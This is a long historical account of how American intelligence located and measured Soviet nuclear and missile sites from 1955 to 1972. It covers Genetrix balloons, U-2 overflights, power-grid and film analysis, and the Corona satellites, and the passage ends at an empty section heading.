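Project Genetrix was the Air Force's first large-scale attempt to photograph the Soviet interior. Crews in Western Europe and Turkey released large plastic balloons, each carrying a camera and a device that dropped ballast to keep the balloon from sinking. The wind carried them east at an average height of 45,800 feet, and the Air Force tried to recover the cameras on the far side of the Soviet Union.

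President Eisenhower approved the launches on 27 December 1955, and by the end of February 1956 the Air Force had released 516 balloons. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), an originally secret official CIA history, reports that the Air Force recovered only 46 cameras. Four had malfunctioned and eight had photographed nothing useful, which left 34 successes, or about one for every 15 balloons launched. Soviet aircraft shot down some of the others, and some dropped their ballast too early and sank. Many drifted too far south, over the Black Sea and the deserts of China, and missed the main targets.

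The CIA had listed nuclear sites for the project, but nobody could steer a balloon to them. The Soviet government collected fallen cameras and gasbags and displayed them in Moscow. The American cover story was weather research, but few people can have believed it after the display. Eisenhower decided the pictures were not worth the irritation the balloons caused, and he stopped the launches in February.

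Some balloons turned up much later. One recovered from the Aleutian Islands in early 1957 contained photographs of Dodonovo, the closed city near Krasnoyarsk, showing new apartment blocks, laboratories and what looked like an enormous mine. The project also helped the U-2 planners. By tracking the balloons, Western radar crews learned about the winds at high altitude. A steel bar in the rigging happened to resonate with the pulses of one type of Soviet radar, which allowed the crews to locate several radars they had not known about.

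### The U-2 and its five-mile strip

Eisenhower had approved the U-2 in late 1954. He feared that losing a military aircraft deep inside the Soviet Union could start a war, so the CIA ran the program with civilian pilots and again used weather research as a cover story. The U-2 was a jet with the long wings of a glider. It could fly at 72,000 feet, above the reach of any fighter or missile then in service, and had a range of 2,950 miles. At its greatest height, flying six knots too fast or too slow could tear off its wings or tail.

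On 4 July 1956 a U-2 flew over the Soviet Union for the first time. The CIA had told Eisenhower that Soviet radar was unlikely to track it, but it did, and Moscow sent a detailed protest. Eisenhower suspended the flights on 10 July. Engineers then tried to hide the aircraft from radar, first with wires strung around it on poles and later with a radar-absorbing coating. Neither worked well, and in April 1957 a test pilot died after the coating made an engine overheat. Eisenhower continued to review every flight himself and allowed few of them. The CIA counted only 17 deep U-2 flights into the Soviet Union by September 1957, seven of them in the previous month.

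With so few flights, the width of the photographs mattered a great deal. The camera could see a long way to either side, but pictures taken at a slant showed less detail, and the best ones came from directly overhead. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes this vertical coverage as an angle of about 21.5 degrees below the aircraft, which agrees with Lowenhaupt's width of five miles. At 72,000 feet, or 13.6 miles, an angle of that size covers this much ground:

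2 × 13.6 × tan(10.75°) ≈ 5.2 miles

A flight of 3,000 miles would therefore cover about 15,000 square miles from overhead, less than 0.2 percent of the Soviet Union. U-2s made 24 deep flights in all, including the one the Soviets shot down. Even if every flight had covered 3,000 miles of new ground, they would have photographed only about 4 percent of the country from overhead.

In May 1957 Eisenhower agreed to a limited number of flights over missile and nuclear sites. An interagency committee chose the sites near Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk and the proving ground near Semipalatinsk as the three main nuclear targets. In July Lowenhaupt began writing a brief on every nuclear target in Soviet Central Asia and Siberia. Planners built each route around one or two of the most important targets and adjusted it to cover less important ones. If a site was long and narrow, they tried to route the plane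 along its length, so that a small error in the map or the navigation would not spoil the photographs.

Some of the evidence about locations was more accurate than it looked. A Jewish refugee who had driven a bread truck to uranium plants in the Fergana Valley drew maps of them for his interrogators. His maps were correct west of a bend in the Syr Darya river, but east of it he had swapped north and south. Returning prisoners confirmed several of his reports. The uranium metal plant at Novosibirsk was easier to locate. Attachés had photographed it from the Trans-Siberian Railway, and analysts could place it to within half a mile.

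### Finding Tomsk-7

The site near Tomsk, now the closed city of Seversk, was much harder to find. The Soviet government had closed the area to foreigners in January 1952, and the Trans-Siberian Railway did not pass through Tomsk. The city was also at the limit of the U-2's range, so a pilot would have no fuel to spare for a search. In the summer of 1957, Lowenhaupt's evidence about the site consisted of three witness reports and a fur hat.

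The most recent report came from an ethnic German who said he had worked in Tomsk as a blacksmith in 1955. He told a US Army interrogator that people there joked that the town should be called "Atomsk". He did not know of any particular nuclear plant, but he had heard of a secret underground one northeast of a railway station called Tomsk II.

Another ethnic German told the British that an enterprise known locally as the Post Box made "fillings for atomic weapons". He had seen its personnel office, a large building with barred windows and a sign. He had also ridden north on one of its buses to visit a friend in a lunatic asylum at the edge of a prohibited area. Trains carried coal, wood and building materials into the area, and from a distance he had seen three tall chimneys giving off black smoke. The interrogator noted that the man had a very poor memory, seemed mentally disturbed and was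 preoccupied with emigrating to Canada.

The third witness, a German prisoner of war, had worked in 1949 as a tailor in a small factory about 12 kilometres north of Tomsk. In April or May, he said, some 12,000 prisoners passed through the baths and delousing station of the nearby Beloborodovo camp in eight days. They then went to work in a fenced area between his factory and the village of Iglakovo. He fitted uniforms for officers from the construction staff and learned that their unit had just finished a large job in Tallinn. His Russian supervisor told him they were building an atomic energy plant.

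Lowenhaupt found this report much more persuasive than the others. The tailor had seen the prisoners himself and could say where they went. But he had only his supervisor's word for what they were building.

In the summer of 1956 a CIA officer, John Craig, obtained the fur hat from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. The Air Force's detection office and the laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission found 50 parts per billion of uranium on its outer surface. At that concentration, 100 grams of fur would contain five millionths of a gram. The uranium contained slightly more uranium-235 than natural uranium does, so someone had enriched it.

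The laboratories also looked for uranium-236 and found none. When an atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it usually splits, but about one time in seven it turns into uranium-236. Bomb explosions make this isotope too. Its absence meant the uranium on the hat was not fallout from a test and had never been inside a reactor. It must have come from an enrichment plant, or from a factory that worked with the plant's product.

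Tests for plutonium, radioactive iodine and separated lithium isotopes were also negative. Lowenhaupt concluded that the site was probably not a reactor with a chemical plant, but these negative tests were much weaker evidence for that than the absence of uranium-236. Iodine-131, the isotope usually associated with such plants, has a half-life of eight days, so less than a thousandth of it would remain after three months. A chemical plant still under construction would not yet have released any plutonium.

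Lowenhaupt also considered whether the site was a factory for weapon components, but he thought the project was far too big for that. He described his target as a uranium enrichment plant and centred it on the place where the tailor had seen the prisoners go to work.

### What the film showed

A U-2 photographed the site in clear weather on 21 August 1957. Pedlow and Welzenbach's official history dates the flight to 20 August, but Lowenhaupt and Pocock's corrections to that history both give the 21st. The tailor had given the right location. According to Lowenhaupt, Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, was delighted and rather surprised that his analysts had known about an atomic site in Siberia.

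The installation covered about 40 square miles along the Tom River. The photo interpreters identified a coal-fired power station of about 400 megawatts, a group of gaseous diffusion buildings, a reactor area, an unfinished plant for separating plutonium, and a waste lake. They wrote that no site in the West combined so many nuclear processes. The table compares what Lowenhaupt had expected with what was there.

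| Possible function | Judgment before the flight | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Probable | Four diffusion buildings in operation and a fifth under construction |
| Plutonium production | Evidence against it | One reactor in operation and two under construction; chemical plant unfinished |
| Making weapon components | Could not explain so large a site | Bukharin lists this among the city's functions |
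| Lithium isotope separation | Evidence against it | None mentioned in the summary of the film |

Lowenhaupt had identified one of the plant's two main functions and had considered but rejected the other. This mistake did no harm, because the camera photographed the reactors anyway. But if he had been wrong about the plant's location by even a few miles, the flight could have missed it.

The distrusted second witness was quite well informed. The site did burn a lot of coal, and the chimneys he saw probably belonged to the power station. According to Bukharin's list, he was also right that the Post Box worked on weapons parts, though he had only heard this from others. His report would not have justified a flight without the evidence from the tailor and the hat.

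The interpreters reported two reactors, one of them nearly finished, but missed a third that was also under construction. They could not tell from the film how long each building had been working.

In the spring of 1958, nine years after the tailor saw the prisoners arrive, a defector filled many of these gaps. He had served at the site from July 1955 to February 1956 as a soldier in a construction brigade. He could say what the buildings were and when several had gone up. He knew the address, Post Box 5, Tomsk, and that the new town was called Berezki, or Birch Woods, after the forest the builders had left around it. He also named the man in charge, Major General Tsarevsky, who had built the steel town of Nizhny Tagil in the 1930s.

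### A proving ground, a new town and an unnoticed mine

Lowenhaupt had only a rough idea where the nuclear proving ground near Semipalatinsk was. He asked Donald Rock of AFOAT-1 to average the positions that seismic stations had calculated for the five largest explosions. The result was a point in empty desert about seventy miles west of the city.

Averaging partly cancels random errors, so the typical error falls with the square root of the number of measurements. If each position was off by about 30 miles, the average of five would still be off by about 13, but the camera's strip extended only two and a half miles to either side of its center. Averaging also could not remove an error shared by all five measurements. Lowenhaupt had so little confidence in the point that he made the cities of Semipalatinsk and Karaganda the official waypoints and bent the route between them to pass over it.

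On 22 August a U-2 flew directly over the proving ground. The pilot, James Cherbonneaux, had often flown over the American test site in Nevada and recognised what was below him. He saw a tower with a device on it and thought the Soviets were about to set it off. They did not do so until 13 September, but four hours after he passed they dropped a different bomb, with a yield of about half a megaton, from an aircraft he had photographed on the ground. The Tomsk flight had crossed part of the proving ground the day before, so the planners had two chances at it, but they were still very lucky to do so well when they knew its position only roughly.

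The flight of 22 August also photographed a modern town of about 20,000 people on the north shore of Lake Balkhash, the headquarters of the Sary Shagan range, where the Soviets developed missile defences. Lowenhaupt calls the town previously unknown and "a real find". Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the pilot was flying a search pattern over the western end of the lake to look for a missile-related installation. Both accounts can be right if someone suspected a missile site in the area but nobody knew about the town. In that case, the discovery owed less to luck than Lowenhaupt's account suggests.

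The film showed that the uranium metal plant at Novosibirsk was larger than expected, and that the Soviets were building what was probably a lithium isotope plant beside it. It also showed a uranium mill at the west end of Lake Issyk-Kul, in the mountains south of Alma-Ata. Lowenhaupt had thought the mill was at the east end. The uranium mines at Bystrovka were also on the film, but nobody noticed them for another year.

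In 1949 Lowenhaupt had expected a clear picture of a plant to reveal most of what he needed. By his own account, he would have been shocked to hear that experts would spend months interpreting such a picture. An interpreter with a few frames of a known site could concentrate on it, but the August flights produced enough film to keep a large staff busy for more than a year, so any site that nobody was looking for had to wait.

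Bad weather prevented U-2s from photographing other targets. When a U-2 flew to photograph Dodonovo, near Krasnoyarsk, thick cloud hid the site, so analysts had only the balloon pictures and rumours of concrete-lined tunnels.

### Tyuratam

The United States first learned of the Soviet test site for long-range missiles, in the Kazakh desert east of the Aral Sea, in 1955, when listening stations picked up radio messages about a large Ministry of Defence construction project. According to David, the messages mentioned great quantities of concrete, as well as railways, power lines and electronic equipment. They also revealed a second project at Klyuchi, on the Kamchatka Peninsula, thousands of miles to the east. Analysts concluded that the first site was probably for launching missiles and the second for observing them as they came down.

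The intercepts did not give the launch site's exact position, but a site of this kind had to have a railway. On 5 August 1957 a U-2 pilot followed the railway lines in that area of desert until he found the site. He did not fly directly over it, so his photographs were taken at an angle and showed few details.

The range had no name in American files. Dino Brugioni, an assistant to the CIA's chief photo interpreter, searched old maps for a name and found a settlement called Tyuratam on a German map from the Second World War. The Soviets later called the range Baykonur, after a town more than 200 miles away.

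On 21 August the Soviet Union carried out the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), launching it from Tyuratam. The Americans had photographed the launch site 16 days earlier, but they had no equipment that could detect a launch from it. They learned of the test on 26 August, when the Soviet news agency TASS announced it. Two days later another U-2 flew directly over the range and took excellent photographs showing one finished launch pad and what was probably a second launch area under construction.

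Photographing Klyuchi took three attempts. Bad weather turned back the first flight in June, and a camera malfunction ruined every third frame on the second. The third flight, in September, succeeded.

### The last flights

After September 1957 Eisenhower allowed very few U-2 flights deep into Soviet territory. The only one in 1958, on 1 March, crossed the Soviet Far East and photographed a strange structure at Malaya Sazanka. Analysts eventually worked out that the Soviets fitted nuclear weapons with their detonators there. Moscow protested within days, and on 7 March Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months.

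Eisenhower relented and allowed another overflight because of a dispute over how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In February 1959 the Secretary of Defense told senators that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States. On 9 July a U-2 flew over the Urals and then Tyuratam, where two more launch pads were under construction. It also photographed the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neivinsk and the unexplained site at Nizhnaya Tura, which turned out to be a place for making and storing nuclear weapons.

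The photographs still did not show how many ICBMs the Soviets had deployed. In early 1960 the Air Force put the number as high as 100, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that there were any. Analysts expected such large missiles to be close to railways, so Dulles wanted U-2s to fly along the lines. A flight in February, with a British pilot, found a new type of bomber but no missile sites. Another on 9 April covered Semipalatinsk, Sary Shagan and Tyuratam. Soviet radar tracked it from early in the flight, but Moscow did not protest, and Eisenhower allowed one more flight, provided it took place by 1 May.

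Francis Gary Powers took off from Peshawar, in Pakistan, on the last permitted day. Every earlier pilot had turned back before crossing the whole Soviet Union, but Powers was to fly across it from south to north and land at Bodø in Norway. His planned route included Tyuratam, the plutonium works at Ozersk, Sverdlovsk, the suspected missile bases at Yurya and Plesetsk, and the naval yards and ports of the far north. The planners mainly wanted a photograph of a deployed ICBM, which would also have shown interpreters what to look for elsewhere.

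On 14 March Colonel William Burke, who was in charge of the program's operations, passed on an Air Force warning that the newest Soviet anti-aircraft missile would probably hit a U-2 at 70,000 feet if the missile crew had enough notice. Burke opposed an alternative route from Greenland partly because the Soviets would have about four hours to track the aircraft. Pedlow and Welzenbach point out that the same objection applied to the route Powers flew, and they attribute the decision to overconfidence after four years without a loss.

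The flight took place on a public holiday, so there was little other air traffic to confuse the Soviet radar operators. They picked up the U-2 before it crossed the Afghan border. About four and a half hours into the flight, a missile exploded just behind the aircraft near Sverdlovsk, at 70,500 feet. Another missile from the same salvo hit a Soviet fighter that was trying to intercept it. The pilot, Powers, parachuted to the ground. The Americans assumed he was dead and announced that a weather plane had strayed off course. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed to spying. Eisenhower permanently ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

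Bukharin misdates the flight to 1961 and is probably also wrong to call it the first over the Ozersk works. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* reports that cloud kept the July 1959 U-2 mission from photographing Kyshtym, the CIA's name for Ozersk. The plane must therefore have come close enough to photograph the works in clear weather, though Lowenhaupt does not say that it passed directly overhead.

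Powers had passed the Ozersk area before the missile hit his plane, but his film never reached the United States. The U-2 program therefore ended without a clear photograph of the plutonium works at Ozersk, the oldest in the Soviet Union, or of the site near Krasnoyarsk that cloud had hidden in 1957. Powers also never reached Plesetsk. According to Pocock, who cites the intelligence historian Matthew Aid, American codebreakers had already identified it as the likely site of the first operational Soviet ICBM base.

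## Working out production from power lines and a film, 1958 to 1961

By the late 1950s the CIA had U-2 photographs of several Soviet nuclear plants, but nobody could tell from them how much uranium or plutonium the plants made. Analysts had been doing little better than guessing at enriched uranium production. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954) reports only meager evidence on enrichment. For that estimate, analysts averaged several things the Soviets might have done and calculated the stockpile from the average. One of their examples allowed for 80 one-megaton uranium bombs by mid-1957.

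In 1958 the Soviets themselves released a magazine photograph of a control room in the Urals and a film about a power station in Siberia, both of which helped Western intelligence work out production.

### The control room in Sverdlovsk

Gaseous diffusion uses so much electricity that a plant's power supply is a rough guide to its size. CIA economists tried to estimate that supply by subtracting what ordinary industry used from the electricity a region generated. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled the power supply of the Boston area, instead traced the generating stations and transmission lines around each nuclear site. According to Lowenhaupt, who worked with him, senior officials doubted that either method would ever give reliable figures.

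In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture from the July issue of *Ogonëk*, a Soviet illustrated magazine. The picture was of the office in Sverdlovsk that ran the Urals electricity network, with a diagram of the network covering the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the edges. Reeves said he had never seen a Soviet control room and knew nobody in America or Britain who could read the symbols, but Lowenhaupt badgered him about it for days.

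Their arguments at least produced a list of open questions: whether the diagram covered the whole Urals or only Sverdlovsk, which voltages it included, which way was north, and whether the dots on the substations stood for transformers or switches. The size of its transformers would show fairly closely how much power a large substation handled, but if the dots were switches, Reeves would have to calculate the flow from the output of the generating stations and the number of lines between them.

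Reeves first identified the Kama hydroelectric station near Perm, in the lower left corner of the photograph. A meter blocked the view of the station's 24 small generators, which would otherwise have been easy to count. But Reeves had seen a diagram of Kama's transmission lines in a Soviet trade journal, and the lines in the photograph were connected in the same way.

He could then follow the lines to other stations. The Soviets had reported building two 220-kilovolt lines from Kama to South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. Another line reached the substation from a power station near Chelyabinsk. British engineers had counted eight generators at that station during a 1957 visit, and five at another station north of Sverdlovsk. The diagram showed eight and five generators in the right places. It therefore covered the whole Urals, with north on the left and east at the top.

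Reeves needed another five months to work out the rest. By his own count, he used 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returning prisoners and about 25 local photographs. He also had some luck when a book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals came out in late 1958 and he found a copy of the *Ogonëk* picture cropped slightly higher up. It showed signs of a 220-kilovolt substation at Verkh-Neivinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. The nuclear sites stood out on the diagram because they had large substations but no cities that needed them.

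The Soviet technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the diagram showed only one arriving from the north. The anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnaya Tura and got only as far as Verkh-Neivinsk. Both lines ran to the enrichment plant there, and only one continued to Sverdlovsk.

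Photographs from the Genetrix balloons settled other points. Reeves could not place South Substation to within 20 miles, and he worried that the name might be a cover for the enrichment plant's own substation. A balloon photograph showed the lines from Kama passing much farther south than he had expected, so the substation had to be well south of Sverdlovsk. Another balloon, recovered from the water in Iceland, had photographed the power-line route from Nizhnaya Tura, which bypassed the industrial city of Nizhny Tagil. Analysts had already supposed that the Nizhnaya Tura power station supplied Verkh-Neivinsk, and Reeves could now conclude that it served only the two secret sites.

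In April 1959 he estimated the power supply to the Verkh-Neivinsk plant at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what Oak Ridge used. He estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, for the plutonium works at Kyshtym, and up to 100 megawatts for the still unidentified site at Nizhnaya Tura.

The U-2 flight of July 1959 provided an unusually quick check on Reeves's work. The dots turned out to be switches, as he had assumed, and the substations looked much as he had predicted. Interpreters concluded that his figure for Verkh-Neivinsk was only about 10 percent high, which would make the real supply about 900 megawatts. Their figure was also an estimate, because photographs don't show the current flowing through equipment, but they had a far better view of the equipment than Reeves had.

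Interpreters returned to the subject two years later, when they also had satellite photographs. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) puts the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 megawatts and lists six substations serving the Verkh-Neivinsk plant. Estimating the plant's consumption by subtracting that of other customers was risky. If the others used 5,500 megawatts, a 5 percent error in that figure would change the estimate for the plant by 275 megawatts.

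The interpreters had also been asked to look south of Sverdlovsk for new industry that might explain why the area had so much power. They found none, but cloud covered much of the ground. Near the town of Arti, two probable power lines disappeared under the cloud, and the interpreters knew of no industry there that would clearly need both. Analysts could therefore use power lines to find new places to search, as well as to assess plants they already knew about.

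### From megawatts to kilograms

Lowenhaupt wrote that a plant's output was directly proportional to the power it consumed. That is roughly true of a diffusion plant as long as its machinery stays the same. But to turn megawatts into kilograms, an analyst also has to know how much enrichment the machinery does per unit of electricity.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of uranium and how thoroughly the plant separates its isotopes. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, calculates that 264 million SWU would have produced about 1,250 tons of 90 percent enriched uranium. That is about 211 SWU per kilogram. A year has 8,760 hours, so a plant's annual output is:

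kilograms = (kilowatts × 8,760) ÷ (kilowatt-hours per SWU × 211)

American diffusion plants later needed about 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The table shows what a plant running all year on 900 megawatts would produce at that efficiency and at three others.

| Electricity per SWU | Enrichment per year | 90 percent uranium per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 kWh | 3.3 million SWU | 15,600 kg |
| 3,000 kWh | 2.6 million SWU | 12,500 kg |
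| 6,000 kWh | 1.3 million SWU | 6,200 kg |
| 9,000 kWh | 0.9 million SWU | 4,200 kg |

A 15 percent error in the power supply changes the answer by 15 percent. Not knowing the efficiency could change it almost fourfold.

The last two rows are closest to the plant's apparent performance. Podvig, using Russian histories of the industry, estimates its capacity at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and about twice that in 1962. If the plant used 900 megawatts, the 1957 capacity would mean nearly 8,800 kilowatt-hours per SWU. If improvements had already raised capacity by a third when the U-2 flew over, the figure would be about 6,600. Some of the electricity may have gone to the town and workshops, but the machines still appear to have been much less efficient than American ones.

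An analyst who knew the power supply exactly and assumed American efficiency would therefore have estimated two to three times the plant's actual output. At Podvig's figure of 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per warhead, the analyst would have expected enough for about 620 warheads a year, when the plant was making enough for perhaps 210 to 280.

Photographs were little help in judging efficiency, which depends on the barriers, the compressors and how the operators run them. The German scientists had lost their access before the Soviets installed most of this capacity. Bukharin notes that a reliable estimate would have required detailed knowledge of the machinery and its operation, which the United States could not get from a distance. Power use became an even poorer guide to production once the Soviets began switching to centrifuges.

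American analysts do not seem to have assumed that Soviet plants were as efficient as American ones. Nonproarchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), a summary of an American estimate from about 1961, gives total Soviet production by mid-1961 as the equivalent of 76,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium-235. If capacity grew steadily between the dates in Podvig's history, the real total was roughly 60,000 kilograms. The estimate would then have been about a quarter too high, which is fairly good given how little anyone knew about the machinery. Analysts may have allowed for less efficient Soviet equipment, or their errors for different plants may have partly cancelled out.

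They did worse at predicting growth. The same estimate forecast 285,000 kilograms by mid-1966, but based on Podvig's figures, the total by then was probably under 200,000.

### The film at Geneva

Electricity consumption is a much poorer guide to plutonium production, because output depends on how much heat a reactor generates, and the reactor uses electricity mainly to pump cooling water. Analysts got their best information on the heat output of Soviet reactors from a film the Soviets showed in public.

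In September 1958, at a United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy, the Soviet delegation announced that a nuclear power station had just started up "somewhere in Siberia". The accompanying film described the first of six planned units. Its reactor contained graphite and 200 tons of natural uranium, and the unit produced 100 megawatts of electricity at 22 percent efficiency. When an American scientist asked where the station was, the Soviets ignored the question and blamed translation difficulties.

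The CIA already suspected that the station in the film was near Tomsk, where a U-2 had photographed two reactors under construction in August 1957. Witnesses and a contaminated fur hat had led analysts to the site. The photographs were too secret to take to Geneva, so Lowenhaupt had tried to memorise them. He recalls in *Somewhere in Siberia* that within seconds of seeing the film, he worked out where the cameraman must have stood. But he did not recognise the station's housing area, and the CIA needed better evidence than his memory.

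The cooling towers were the first sign that the station was not quite what the Soviets said. A unit that turns 22 percent of its heat into 100 megawatts of electricity must shed about 355 megawatts of waste heat. Towers of this type, which analysts knew from an ordinary power station in Tomsk, could each handle 200 to 220 megawatts, so two would have been enough. The U-2 had photographed six under construction, apparently three for each reactor. With three towers in use, each reactor would produce about 600 megawatts of waste heat, and the efficiency would be only about 14 percent.

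Americans who had seen the film reported anything from two to five towers. Lowenhaupt went to the last showing and counted four. He thought the fourth was a spare that the builders had finished early. Reactor specialists also favoured the lower efficiency. The reactor looked to them like the early Hanford reactors turned on end, and they thought its designers had built it mainly to make plutonium.

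The Soviets did not intend to hand over the film. The CIA had American reactor engineers at the conference, who divided the station among themselves so that each could watch for particular details. They also photographed the screen with two Leica cameras and very fast film, which Lowenhaupt had loudly insisted was impossible. The Soviets later released parts of the film, but without most of the soundtrack and many of the more interesting shots. Some of the engineers' photographs proved crucial.

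### Windows, shadows and a gauge

In Washington, Frank McKeon of the CIA began measuring the reactor. He had bought equipment for the Hanford reactors during the war and knew their pumps and instruments well. From pictures of the control panels he counted 20 control rods, 20 safety rods and 2,100 positions for fuel rods.

McKeon wanted to measure the distance between the fuel rods, because it depends on the type of reactor. In a graphite reactor running on natural uranium, it should be about 8 inches. To measure it from a photograph, he needed an object of known size, but he could find no standard item in any of the pictures.

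He eventually found four pictures that would let him work out the reactor's size if he could measure one wall. The first showed a fuel rod hanging against that wall between two windows. The second showed the same rod above an air vent, the third showed the vent, the floor and part of the reactor, and the fourth showed the vent and the reactor's upper surface.

McKeon and his colleagues took the scale from the U-2 photograph, which showed that the tall part of the reactor building was 126 feet long. They allowed 12 feet for the end walls and eaves, which left 114 feet for seven equal spaces between steel beams. Each space was about 16.3 feet, very close to 5 metres, a length Soviet builders would likely have chosen.

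McKeon still had to decide which wall was in the picture, because the windows on the short sides were closer together than those on the long ones. The shadows sloped downwards, as they would in sunlight but probably not under floodlights. He reasoned that at 57 degrees north the sun could not shine towards the south, so the light had to be late afternoon sun coming through a west window onto the north wall. This was not quite right, because in midsummer the sun at that latitude sets well north of west and could light a south wall for a while in the evening. But McKeon also knew that a window was missing from the wall in the picture, and the U-2 photograph showed a tower that would have blocked a window at that point on the north side.

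Photo interpreters then found from the pictures that the reactor was 37 feet across and stood 20 feet from the walls. With 12 feet for the walls and eaves, the building would be 89 feet wide, exactly the width they had measured from the air. The fuel rods were about 8.5 inches apart, close to the expected 8. At that spacing, a circle 37 feet across has room for about 2,130 rods, which agrees well with McKeon's count of 2,100.

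One of the photographs taken in the cinema showed the gauges for the control rods, and the scale on one gauge ended at 7.5 metres. A control rod travels the full height of the reactor's core, so the core was about 24.5 feet high. McKeon divided the 200 tons of uranium among 2,100 rods of that length and found that each had to be about 1.2 inches thick, much like the fuel at Hanford. This similarity suggested that the Soviets had told the truth about the 200 tons.

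### Two possible power levels

McKeon moved to work on China, and Jack Lundin, a physical chemist, took over. Lundin asked Reeves to identify the turbines. Reeves knew from Soviet drawings that the beams in turbine halls were 6 metres apart, which gave the interpreters a scale for the machines. He then spent days looking through Soviet books and journals before he found a matching design in a picture from November 1957, which showed the low-pressure half of a turbine made in Kharkov.

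In the Siberian station this half ran alone, on steam at only about 108 degrees Celsius. Steam that cool cannot produce electricity efficiently, and Reeves and Lundin estimated the efficiency at 14 percent. At that efficiency, the 100 megawatts of electricity required about 700 megawatts of heat.

But the reactor could also run at a much higher power. The U-2 photograph showed a discharge channel leading from the main pumphouse, so instead of recirculating the same water, the operators could take in cold water, heat it in the reactor, use some of the heat to make steam, and discharge the rest with the water. Lundin and Reeves calculated a flow of about 42,000 gallons, presumably per minute. At 700 megawatts, that much water would warm by about 60 degrees Celsius. Water that started cold could safely warm by about 150 degrees, which would allow the reactor to run at 1,700 megawatts, though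 the station would still make only 100 megawatts of electricity.

At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, a year of continuous running would produce about 255 kilograms at the lower power and 620 at the higher, enough for about 40 or 100 bombs of the Nagasaki type. Lowenhaupt wrote that the analysts had worked out the characteristics of Soviet plutonium reactors "with very great precision indeed". This was true of the reactor's dimensions, but its output could vary by a factor of more than two depending on how the operators cooled it, and the analysts could not tell from the film how the reactor was run after filming.

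The higher figure was probably nearer the truth for reactors of this general type. The Soviets later built three ADE reactors at the same site, and according to Podvig, each produced about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year. American analysts had no such figure to check their estimates against. According to Nonproarchive, the estimate from about 1961 identified plutonium production at Kyshtym and Tomsk, but the available evidence still led to different figures for how much the Soviets had made.

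## Corona satellites and the list of sites, 1960 to 1972

On 19 August 1960, less than four months after a Soviet missile ended the U-2 flights, an American aircraft near Hawaii caught a capsule of film descending from orbit. The film came from Corona, the first photographic reconnaissance satellite. Corona photographed so much more ground than the U-2, which covered a five-mile strip, that analysts could search the film for sites that no source had reported.

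### How Corona worked

The CIA and the US Air Force ran Corona together and disguised it as a scientific program called Discoverer. One early rocket carried four black mice. Kenneth Greer wrote a secret history of the program in 1973, which the CIA (1995) later declassified and published. According to Greer, twelve launches in a row failed between February 1959 and June 1960. Film tore in the vacuum of space, and small rockets meant to steady the capsule exploded. The engineers had no wreckage to examine, so they had to work out the cause of each failure from radio signals.

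The satellite flew in a low orbit that passed near both poles. The Earth turned beneath it, so each pass crossed the Soviet Union farther west than the one before. The first successful satellite took 94.5 minutes to complete an orbit. In that time the Earth turns 23.6 degrees, or about 940 miles at the latitude of Sarov. The camera photographed a much narrower band, so a one-day mission left wide gaps for later missions to fill.

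The panoramic camera scanned from side to side across the direction of flight and exposed a long strip of film on each sweep. The satellite passed over the ground at about five miles a second. Even in 1/500 of a second it moved more than 50 feet, so the camera had to compensate for the motion to keep the picture from blurring.

The exposed film wound into a capsule. After 17 orbits, seven of them over Soviet-bloc territory, the satellite tilted and released the capsule. A rocket slowed the capsule so that it fell out of orbit, and a parachute opened at 60,000 feet. A one-second timing error would move the landing point by five miles. Captain Harold Mitchell's aircraft, trailing a hook, caught the parachute on the third attempt.

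If the aircraft missed, the capsule floated long enough for a ship or helicopter to reach it. If neither did, a plug of compressed salt dissolved and let in water, sinking the capsule before anyone else could find it. This precaution did not help in 1964, when a capsule from a broken satellite landed on a farm in Venezuela. Locals made parts of it into household utensils and toys before American officers bought back the rest.

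The first film covered at least a million square miles of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, more than all the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union combined. Interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites on it. Each of the seven passes covered an average of over 140,000 square miles, more than nine times the area directly beneath a 3,000-mile U-2 flight.

Corona's pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's. The first Corona camera had a ground resolution of 40 feet, roughly the size of the smallest detail an interpreter could make out. Later cameras improved this to about 10 feet and then, from 1967, to 5 or 6 feet. From 1962 most of the satellites carried two cameras, one tilted 15 degrees forward and the other 15 degrees back. Their paired pictures gave a three-dimensional view, so interpreters could judge heights. The top of a 100-foot chimney, for example, would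 shift by about 54 feet relative to its base between the two pictures.

Nobody could see the film until the capsule came down. President Eisenhower looked at the first pictures six days after the catch. Later satellites carried two capsules but stayed up longer, and by 1966 even the first capsule might spend a week in orbit, so some of its pictures could be a week old before anyone developed them. The delay made Corona a poor source of warning about an attack, but it mattered much less for closed cities, which took years to build.

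Cloud was a bigger problem, but repeated missions gradually overcame it. If cloud hid a site on half of all passes, and passes were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be one in 32. The real odds were worse because some regions are cloudy for months at a time. Only 12 of the first 30 missions produced useful film. By the time the program ended in May 1972, the Americans had recovered 165 capsules.

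With enough coverage, analysts could also conclude that something did not exist. A 1968 intelligence report stated that the Soviets had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. Greer writes that the report could be so definite only because analysts were confident that Corona would have photographed any new complex. That reasoning works for missile complexes, which are large and distinctive, but would not work for a laboratory that looked like any other building.

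### What a closed city looked like from above

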